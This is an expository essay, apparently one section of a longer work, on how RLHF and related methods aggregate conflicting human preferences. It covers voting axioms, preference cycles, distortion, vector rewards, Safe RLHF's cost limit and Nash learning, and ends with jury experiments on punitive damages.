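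*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) extends the comparison with voting. It treats conflicts between labellers as real differences in values and studies the standard training objective as a way of aggregating those values.

### When replies share features

When every labeller prefers one reply to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred reply higher, but a reward model that scores replies by their features may not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this failure can occur with *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature of a reply by a fixed weight and add the results.

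An example with numbers adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose replies differ in detail and warmth. Three-quarters of labellers give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The rest dislike detail, giving it a weight of −1, and give warmth a weight of 0.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 75% | Value to the 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
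| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F+ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The labels for D, E and F show only that 75% of labellers prefer the more detailed reply in each pair. Detail rises in equal steps from F to E to D, so it can explain these labels without warmth. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.76 and warmth a weight of about 0. F+ therefore scores slightly less than F, even though every labeller prefers F+.

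The full proof gives each of the three main replies a near-copy like F+ and includes all the comparisons between them. The comparison of F with F+ hardly affects the weights, because the two replies are so alike that any moderate weights give a prediction close to 50%. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of others. Training with any of these losses can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when a linear reward could have produced it.

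Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, which scores each reply by how many others it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining reply that some linear reward can put there. It never overrides a unanimous preference. This fixes both faults. In the example with X, Y and Z, X would score highest because it beats both of the others.

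Their results were theoretical, and two papers from 2026 bring them closer to practice. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, so ignoring a unanimous preference means choosing a reply that is worse by every principle. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy show that changing how much each comparison counts in the Bradley–Terry loss can repair both faults. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that can handle cycles. On both artificial and real data, it still violates the two standards, but less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

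Real reward models are linear only in their last layer. If training also adjusts the layers that produce the features, the theorem no longer applies directly. Dong and colleagues study what happens as the features become richer. When the features can't distinguish two replies, the model has to score them alike and loses information about which one labellers prefer. Richer features let the model distinguish more replies, but this gives it more comparisons to fit, and some of those may form cycles that no scores can fit. In tests on artificial data and on people's preferences among jokes and sushi, adding features reduced the error from lost information and increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

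A model with richer features can always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so its best possible fit to the same preferences can't be worse. Any rise in total error probably reflects imperfect fitting rather than an advantage of poorer features.

### When scores can represent a majority

Fitting exact percentages is demanding, and a developer might be content if the higher score always went to the reply that most labellers prefer. Liu and colleagues, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, prove that such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, assuming that no pair is exactly tied. A cycle rules them out because it would require a reply to score higher than itself. Without cycles or ties, majority preferences form a ranking, which can always be turned into scores.

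The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but training may not find them. In the example with X, Y and Z, there is no cycle, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 would match every majority, but Bradley–Terry training still puts Y first. It is sure to find the right order only if the percentages themselves fit the formula. In that case, it doesn't matter which pairs the developers sample, as long as the comparisons link all the replies.

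Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails so many of the standards that voting theorists set. They argue that it meets the important ones under mild assumptions. As Dong and colleagues describe the result, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, RLHF produces that ranking when a single labeller judges each pair. Having one label per pair helps because a reply's wins then equal the number of rivals it beat, so a reply that beat all its rivals must have the most wins.

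But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. Suppose a different labeller, chosen at random, judges each pair among X, Y and Z. Y always beats Z, so it comes first whenever it beats X, which has a probability of 0.4. X comes first only if it wins both of its comparisons, which has a probability of 0.36. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three replies tie. The reward model reflects its labels in every case, but it puts Y first more often than X, even though 60% of people prefer X.

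### How likely cycles are, and how much they matter

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of replies grows. They assume at least three labellers, each of whom ranks all the replies independently according to a *Luce model*. In this model every reply has a positive strength. A labeller's first choice is a random draw in which each reply's chance is its share of the total strength, her second choice is a similar draw from the remaining replies, and so on. If the strengths stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle among *n* replies is at least

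$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the limits and on the number of labellers.

The probability rises so fast because more replies contain more groups of three that could form a cycle. If three labellers rank three equally strong replies at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty replies contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 44%. With 300 replies, it is at least 99.7%.

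This result is about a growing number of replies, although Dong and colleagues describe it as being about a growing pool of labellers. Under a Luce model, the chance that a random labeller ranks one reply above another is the first reply's share of the two replies' combined strength, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If developers could ask everybody, the preferences would fit a reward model perfectly. The cycles come from using a few labellers to represent the whole population. A reply that 60% of people prefer loses a vote among three random labellers 35% of the time, but among 101 only about 2% of the time.

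When all the strengths are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, so a reward model that turns a cycle among three labellers into a tie has corrected a sampling error. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect cycles in the majority votes of small panels, but much less reason to think that people's preferences as a whole are cyclic.

A whole population's preferences can form a cycle too, as the medicine example shows. Liu and colleagues divided imaginary populations at random among the six possible rankings of three replies and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. Real people's opinions aren't random, so the rate among them may be different.

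Even a real cycle may do little harm if people are almost evenly split between the replies in it. Suppose 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C, and 51% prefer C to A. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, only 51% would have preferred the one that beats it. Equal scores are again the best fit, but each prediction is now wrong by only 1 percentage point, instead of 17 in the two-to-one case. The cycle adds 0.0002 to the loss per comparison, compared with 0.057 in that case. When the margins are small, this extra loss grows roughly with their square, and so does the lower bound that Dong and colleagues derive.

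A cycle also matters less if the best reply beats every reply in it. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three replies form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. A developer who only wants the best reply can ignore the cycle. But Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions about labellers, such an overall winner becomes rare as the number of replies grows.

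Small differences in score can matter more later in training. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model trained hard enough, with a weak enough penalty for changing, ends up always giving the reply with the highest score. If chance puts one reply in a near-tie slightly ahead, users may never see the others. Developers usually stop training before this point, so the other replies become rarer but don't disappear.

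### How much average benefit is lost

Labellers can split evenly even when a lot is at stake. Half of them may love a reply that the other half hate, or a small group may care much more than everyone else. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much is lost when an alignment method misses this. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and assume that each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

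Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one reply and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a little from every reply except that one. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50. If each user makes only one comparison, the data can't show which reply the minority needs. Equal scores can therefore result from indifference, a cycle, or a small minority with a lot at stake.

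The size of the loss depends on how reliably people choose. If a user would pick her least favourite reply over her favourite 1% of the time, no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3. The bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a penalty for changing the language model is then about 5.5.

With the penalty, RLHF can do much worse. The following figures, which follow the structure of their proof, show how.

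| Reply | Utility to 96% of users | Utility to 4% of users | Average utility | Wins against K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

About 70% of users would choose G over H, and G is worth five times as much on average. But suppose nearly all the training comparisons involve K. The reward model then scores G and H by how often each is chosen over K. H is chosen slightly more often, so it scores higher.

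This wouldn't matter if the chatbot could give reply K, which has the highest score. But suppose the language model almost never wrote K before this stage of training, and the penalty keeps it close to how it started. That leaves G and H, and RLHF trains the model to give H. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially as users' choices become more reliable. If developers don't draw the two replies in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit. They also show that Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't give replies a single score, achieves the lowest distortion that any method could guarantee from one comparison per user.

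The same arithmetic affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend heavily on which chatbots are paired, and note that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked ones more often.

Their worst case for RLHF needs a large mismatch between the replies that labellers compare and those the language model tends to write. They left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that if labellers compare replies drawn from the same distribution as the model's own outputs, RLHF can bring average usefulness close to the highest level any model could reach. A mismatch makes some loss inevitable, but the loss can be severe only when the two distributions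 are very far apart.

The example with G, H and K fits this finding. If the developers had taken their pairs from the language model's own replies, K would hardly have appeared, labellers would mostly have compared G with H directly, and G would have scored higher. Developers can prevent some of the damage by choosing their comparisons well. But the scores still depend on the pool even when the distributions match. If a language model often writes Z, its replies will still supply the comparisons that put Y above X.

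## The view that values should be kept separate

A developer can keep each reply's scores separate instead of merging them into one. Reply A from the medicine example would keep its 9 for helpfulness, 2 for caution and 5 for kindness. This list of scores, called a *vector*, shows that A is helpful but reckless, which a total of 16 does not.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that learning agents should receive vector rewards, partly because goals change. If a developer who has weighted the three criteria equally decides that kindness should count double, she can work out from the vectors, but not from the old totals alone, that C now wins instead of B. Similarly, an agent that learns from vectors can track how its actions affect every criterion, including those that currently count for little. When the weights change, it can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has seen only totals has to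 learn again.

Their argument from biology is weaker because a single score can depend on the animal's condition. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, since an animal in pain has to respond immediately, while a hungry one can wait for hours or days. But a score could give food very little value just after a meal and more value than relief from pain when the animal is starving.

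Vectors also don't determine which reply the chatbot should give, since each of the three medicine replies is the best on one criterion. Vamplew and colleagues leave that choice to a separate rule, which need not be a weighted sum. Vectors therefore prevent misrepresentation only until somebody has to choose. Two developers with the same vectors can then adopt different rules, so divergence can return.

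### A balanced option that no weights select

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, whose average scores for helpfulness and caution are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If helpfulness has a weight of *w* and caution a weight of 1 − *w*, the policies' totals are

$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and the balanced policy never has the highest total, whatever the weights. Yet all three policies are on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other available policy does at least as well on both criteria and better on one. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, a weighted sum can never be highest for a policy that lies in a dent in this front, as the balanced one does here.

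An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two extremes averages (5, 5), which beats the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both criteria. A developer who cares only about averages therefore has no reason to want the balanced policy. She may still want the agent to toss the coin, but a weighted sum gives it no reason to. With equal weights, both extremes and every random choice between them score 5.

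The coin toss is less attractive if each user gets only one reply, because half the users get a reckless reply and half get a useless one. A developer who wants every reply to be balanced can still use a single score, by scoring each reply on the criterion it does worse on. If a policy's replies all have the same scores, the extreme policies then get 0, the balanced policy gets 4, and the coin toss averages 0.

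### Goals that one reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about agents that take many steps. Each criterion has its own *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action. A policy's score on a criterion is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If any single Markovian reward reproduces a ranking of all possible policies based on these scores, then a weighted sum of the criteria's rewards does too. Skalse and Abate compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem about adding up people's utilities.

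Many natural goals are not weighted sums, so no single Markovian reward can express them except in special cases.

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | By the first criterion, using the next only to break ties | The criteria that distinguish policies all rank them in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Worst case | By the lowest score on any criterion | One criterion always has the lowest score |
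| Several thresholds | By how many criteria reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| One limit | By the first criterion until it reaches the limit, then by the second | The limit never matters, or both criteria rank policies alike |

The coin toss shows why a single reward can't express the worst-case goal. Policies that score (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same worst score, so the reward would have to give them equal totals. An agent that tossed a coin at the start to choose between them would expect that same total. But its expected scores would be (5, 5), which is better than either policy under the worst-case goal.

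Two comparisons show that a weighted sum cannot represent a minimum requirement for one value. Suppose policies must score at least 5 for caution, and those that do are ranked by helpfulness. A policy that scores 5 for caution and 1 for helpfulness then beats one that scores 4 and 9, so a weighted sum would have to give caution more than eight times the weight of helpfulness. But a policy that scores 5 and 2 beats one that scores 6 and 1, which requires helpfulness to have the larger weight. No positive weights meet both conditions.

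Putting helpfulness strictly ahead of caution in a single number would require giving helpfulness an infinite weight. A reviewer can avoid this by adding a hundredth of the caution score to the helpfulness score, but only if the scores are whole numbers. Expected totals are not whole numbers, so whatever fraction the reviewer picks, two policies may differ so little in helpfulness that caution decides between them.

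The theorem depends on treating a goal as a ranking of every policy. If a developer wants one particular policy, and it always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markovian reward makes that policy the best. Skalse and Abate require a full ranking because training in complex settings seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The result matters less for a reward model that scores finished replies, because it can easily score each reply by its weakest criterion. It still can't rank chatbots by their average score on their weakest criterion.

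### Treating harm as a limit

Under a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. The best-known alternative in chatbot training keeps a separate score for harm and sets a limit on it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labellers to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained one network on the helpfulness rankings to give a reward *R*, and another on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks to give a cost *C*. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no meaningful zero, but the safety marks set one for *C*, so that harmful replies should have a positive cost and safe replies a negative cost.

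The researchers wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then maximises

$$R - \lambda C$$

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ can fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a "learned price" for breaking the limit.

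After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the chatbot more helpful. Not all of this came from the limit, because the researchers also collected new attack prompts between rounds. In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues compared the method with fixed λ values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The very low and very high values improved one criterion but worsened the other, and even 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ.

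This is surprising, because a limit amounts to a weight once training has settled. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), fixing λ turns the constrained problem into ordinary training on a weighted sum. If λ settled at 1.5, ideal training with a fixed weight of 1.5 and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model would produce the same chatbot. Perhaps none of the seven values was the right weight. Safe RLHF's practical advantage is probably that it finds a suitable weight without a search.

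Setting a limit is still a different decision from setting a weight. A fixed weight holds constant how much helpfulness is given up to avoid each unit of harm and lets the amount of harm vary, while a limit fixes the amount of harm and lets the weight vary. If users begin to ask more dangerous questions, retraining under the same limit will increase the weight on harm. A limit suits a developer who knows how much harm is acceptable but not how much helpfulness to give up to avoid it. Two developers with the same values could still set different limits, just as they could choose different weights.

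The limit on the average also allows some of the trading it was meant to prevent, since nine replies with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit. Its guarantee requires a larger penalty if the developer will tolerate only a smaller violation, but in practice the method uses a moderate penalty, so somebody still has to choose a weight.

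Adjusting λ during training can also reverse which reply ranks higher. Suppose one reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the first leads 2.5 to 1.5, but with λ at 2, the second leads 3 to 1. The reversals stop if λ settles, but λ can also swing back and forth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too strongly.

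### Learning the criteria and the weights separately

Safe RLHF gives everybody the same trade-off, whereas research on *value systems* tries to learn what each value means and then, separately, how much each person or group cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward for each value and then a set of weights for each person. In one of their simulations, which models route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's, the values are correlated, and this makes the weights harder to learn. If the safest route is usually also the quickest, a driver who takes it doesn't show whether she cares more about safety or speed.

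A related method groups people with similar weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask each person to compare pairs of behaviours on each value and overall. Everyone's answers about a value help train one shared reward for it. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices and adjusting the rewards and weights to fit the new groups. During training, people also compare behaviours that the agent has recently tried.

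They tested this on simulated firefighters who had to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and on simulated drivers who cared about reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The main measure was the share of each person's comparisons that the group's weights reproduced, averaged across people.

| Method | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.968 | 0.908 |
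| Earlier method that learns several rewards without grouping people | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Earlier grouping method without questions during training | 0.915 | 0.771 |

None of these methods gives everybody one shared score, so the results don't show how much is lost by using one. The simulated people also chose by weighted sums, and their weights came only from the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach. The tests therefore show that the method can recover such weights when they exist, but don't show that real people have them.

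If real groups do have stable weights, the method avoids describing two groups with an average that fits neither. Their weights still differ, so a city that builds one road for both groups has to choose whose weights to use, and a chatbot that adapts to each group will answer the same question differently depending on who asks.

### Letting replies compete

Cycles need a different remedy, because they can occur within a single criterion when people disagree about it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that takes two replies and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. Because the network doesn't have to give either reply a score, it can represent the cycle among the medicine replies, which no set of scores can reproduce.

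The chatbot can't simply pick the highest score, so it learns by playing a game. It writes a reply, an opponent writes another, and the chatbot's reward is the probability that people prefer its reply. In the researchers' main version, the opponent is a blend of the current chatbot and the one that training started from. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the goal is

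$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where π and π′ are two ways of answering. The solution π\* is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no opponent can beat it more than half the time. In the medicine example, a chatbot that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its games to one that always gave C. A chatbot that gives each reply a third of the time wins half its games against any opponent.

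Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two replies are exactly tied, the equilibrium is a mixture of replies if and only if no reply beats all the others. If one does, the chatbot always gives it. Nash learning therefore avoids the reversal in the example with X, Y and Z. Reward-model training put Y first, but X beats both rivals, so Nash learning chooses X with or without Z. However, the 40% who rank X last never get the reply they want, so Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities.

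A third reply can still cause a reversal when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 20% of people rank three replies A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. In equilibrium, the chatbot gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Without C, it would always give A, but adding C makes it give B three times as often as A.

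A lottery also moves the inconsistency to the users, because two people with the same values can ask the same question about their medicine and get different replies by chance. Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects people's diversity. In their example of three nearly equal groups, a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a fully trained reward-based chatbot switch entirely from one reply to another, while the Nash mixture barely changes. Their argument is good when people ask for opinions or jokes, but less persuasive for medical advice, where a patient may reasonably want to know why she got the reckless reply.

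Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best of their 12 Nash variants to the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but only five variants beat the RLHF model in more than half of their comparisons. They warn that the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better, partly because the two used different learned preference models. A later method, Nash Prox, has a proof that training converges, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports tests of the method on language models.

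### Objectives with explicit uncertainty

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. His evidence comes from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that some appealing principles can't all be true. One of these proofs starts with a population of very happy people and makes four comparisons.

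1. Making these people slightly happier and adding a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. Sharing welfare equally among everyone, at a level just above that of the added people, is at least as good.
3. Making everyone in this equal population slightly better off is an improvement.
4. But the original happy population is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low welfare.

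Together these form a cycle, so no complete ranking can respect all four principles, even one learned from human feedback. One could reject a principle, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which one to reject.

He proposes two alternatives. An agent could have a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The agent has to be uncertain about at least two comparisons in the cycle, because transitivity would restore a single missing one from the others. Or the agent could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the *n* principles in a cycle, so the chances of breaking each principle add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 1/*n* chance of being broken, which is 25% for the four above.

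Eckersley suggests that an agent that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, or treat the options as equally good, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Treating them as equal brings back the ties that the small-improvement argument rules out, and choosing freely among them risks value leakage. If the agent assigns probabilities to the possible rankings, it could take the action most likely to be best when that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for help, but someone has to set the margin. If the agent gave equal probability to the three rankings of the medicine replies, each reply would have a one-in-three chance of being best, and the agent would always have to ask.

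Eckersley's proposal avoids cycles, as well as the misrepresentation that comes from ranking everything. It passes the hard choices to whoever supervises the agent, and two supervisors may decide them differently. That may be acceptable when decisions are rare and serious, such as allocating scarce medical treatment, but a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day can't refer many of them to a person.

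### Comparisons with training on a single reward

Most current methods for training a model on several goals still add the rewards together. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes them as building a calibrated weighted sum while trying to stop any one part from dominating. Much of the recent research is therefore about when to add the rewards rather than whether to add them.

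The stage at which rewards are added together can matter. GRPO, a widely used training method, generates several replies to each question and judges each reply by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a reply can score one point for each of two goals, and a group has two replies, one of which scores zero. The other is one standard deviation above the average whether it scores one point or two, so training on the sum encourages it equally in both cases. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward separately before adding them, which in this example gives a reply that meets both goals twice the encouragement of a reply that meets one. It reports consistently better results than GRPO on mathematics, coding and using software tools.

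Later tests were less favourable. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compared both methods with a third, WAS-PO, by their accuracy on new questions.

| Training method | Three rewards | Four rewards (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.397 | 0.521 and 0.517 |
| GDPO | 0.446 | 0.517 and 0.515 |
| WAS-PO | 0.438 | 0.485 and 0.487 |

With three rewards, GDPO was more accurate on average than GRPO and its results varied much less between runs, but the advantage disappeared with four. Two runs are too few to be sure, but standardising each reward separately doesn't seem to be reliably better.

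Standardising also doesn't ensure that more important values take priority. If a correct answer gets +0.5 for accuracy and −0.8 for length, the sum is −0.3, so training discourages the correct answer. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage priority inversion".

Papers on methods that search for the Pareto front report larger gains. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for harmlessness and length. The model's average harmlessness reward was 0.44, at least 0.57 higher than with weighted-sum training or another multi-objective method. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports better results than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, and better trade-offs than weighted-sum training across a range of weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference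 Optimization* (2025) maximises one goal while setting minimum levels for the others, and its 1.3-billion-parameter models also beat their baselines. Each method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and the models were small by current standards.

Other researchers postpone the trade-off until after training. *SMOPD* (2026) trains a separate teacher model for each reward and balances them when it merges what they have learned. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) keeps the rewards separate and combines the next-word predictions of the resulting models. This gives developers some of the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues wanted, but the models still need weights when they are combined. In theory, the result may not even differ much from adding the rewards. Ideal training with the usual penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its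 reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Blending two such models by multiplying their probabilities, raised to the powers *w* and 1 − *w*, gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,[\,w r_1(y) + (1-w) r_2(y)\,]/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce exactly this model. Real systems predict one word at a time and training is imperfect, so the two approaches can still differ in practice.

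There is less evidence on whether separate scores help chatbots with the hardest conflicts. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the replies handled the problem well, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The researchers partly blame scalar rewards, but they did not compare models trained on one score with models trained on several.

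## Do people who share values disagree once they must give a number?

In some American civil cases, a jury can order a defendant to pay *punitive damages*, which are meant as punishment and are added to any compensation for the victim. Jurors have to turn a moral judgement into a dollar amount, usually with little guidance. Punitive damages are therefore a good test of whether people who agree about right and wrong disagree once they have to give a number.

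### One set of cases on three scales

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested this with 899 people eligible for jury service. They recruited them from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. They wrote ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Every case had one version with a medium-sized company and one with a large company, and four cases also varied how badly the customer was hurt, which made 28 versions. Each participant read one version of every case and assumed that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for a legal audience.

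Each participant answered only one of three questions. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how much the company deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The third group decided how many dollars the company should pay in punitive damages.

To measure agreement, the researchers simulated juries. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for all 28 versions and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 means the sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

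| Question | Agreement, juries of 12 | Agreement, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Punitive damages, in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the version that people most wanted to punish, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million, so a defendant's penalty would have depended heavily on which 12 people sat on the jury.

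Verdicts on the 0-to-6 punishment scale even predicted the public's dollar awards better than dollar verdicts did. The researchers defined the community's view of a case as the median award among everyone who had set a dollar figure for it. The correlation with this median was 0.77 for punishment verdicts and 0.69 for dollar verdicts.

Ratings and dollar awards are both numbers, so having to give a number can't be what made the juries diverge on the awards. Combining considerations doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the customer's injury was worse, people found the company's behaviour no more outrageous, but they wanted to punish it slightly more. The punishment rating therefore combined judgements about conduct and harm, and juries agreed on it about as well as on outrage alone. This was an easy test, though, because harm had a small effect and varied in only four of the ten cases.

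### Scales without a reference point

The researchers' explanation comes from experiments on loudness and brightness. When psychologists ask people to rate sounds with any number they like, the answers vary widely. One listener might call a sound 200 and another call it 10. But if the first listener then gives a louder sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25. They agree that the louder sound is two and a half times as loud as the first, and differ only in the number they gave the first sound. Psychologists usually prevent this difference by giving everyone a *modulus*, a reference sound with an assigned number.

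Jurors don't get a modulus. If juror *i* thinks that case *c* deserves punishment of severity $s_c$, the award is roughly

$$D_{ic} = k_i\,s_c$$

where $k_i$ is the juror's own private rate of exchange between severity and dollars. Two jurors can agree on every $s_c$ and still have very different values of *k*. Suppose both think that one company behaved two and a half times as badly as another. The first juror would make them pay $500,000 and $200,000, and the second would make them pay $25,000 and $10,000. If the first juror hears only the milder case and the second hears only the worse one, the company that behaved better pays $200,000 and the other pays $25,000. Both jurors would reject that outcome.

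The 0-to-6 scales avoid much of this because they have a top as well as a bottom, and both ends are defined in words. Some experimental evidence suggests that a reference point helps with dollar amounts too. Sunstein and colleagues describe a 1997 study of awards for pain and suffering, in which Michael Saks and colleagues told some participants the average award for similar injuries, the range that contained 80% of such awards, both of these, or the awards in four similar cases. According to Sunstein and colleagues, each kind of information greatly reduced the variation.

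A shared reference point can make people agree on the wrong answer. Real jurors often base their awards on the sum that the plaintiff's lawyer asks for, which has little to do with how much punishment the defendant deserves. If every juror starts from the same arbitrary figure, their awards will differ less but may less accurately reflect how much punishment they think the defendant deserves.

Jurors may also have disagreed over dollars partly because they gave different weights to a company's size. Their awards averaged $1,009,994 against large companies and $526,398 against medium-sized ones, although size had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment. Jurors probably thought that a rich company would hardly notice a small penalty. Differences in the weight they gave to size would make their dollar awards differ without affecting their ratings. The experiment can't separate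 this from differences in *k*.

### What happened when juries talked

Simulated juries don't discuss the case, and discussion might have brought people's judgements closer together. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries, nearly all of six members. Each jury watched a video of one of 15 injury cases. Its members first wrote down their own judgements and then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Every jury did this twice for the same case, once in dollars and once on a punishment scale from 0 to 8.

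Agreement between sets of juries was 0.69 on the punishment scale and 0.24 in dollars. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Texas, because the juries were smaller and the cases were different. But the gap between the scales was about as large as in Texas, and this time the same people used both scales.

The most direct evidence of the mapping problem comes from juries that gave identical ratings.

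| Punishment rating | Number of juries | 10th percentile award | Median award | 90th percentile award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | $0 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | 90 | $200,000 | $825,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 6 | 74 | $500,000 | $2,750,000 | $25,000,000 |

Some juries that gave the same rating had heard different cases, so details of those cases could explain part of the range. But the size of the company and the compensation were the same in every case, which leaves few obvious reasons for one jury to award 25 times as much as another when both gave a rating of 4.

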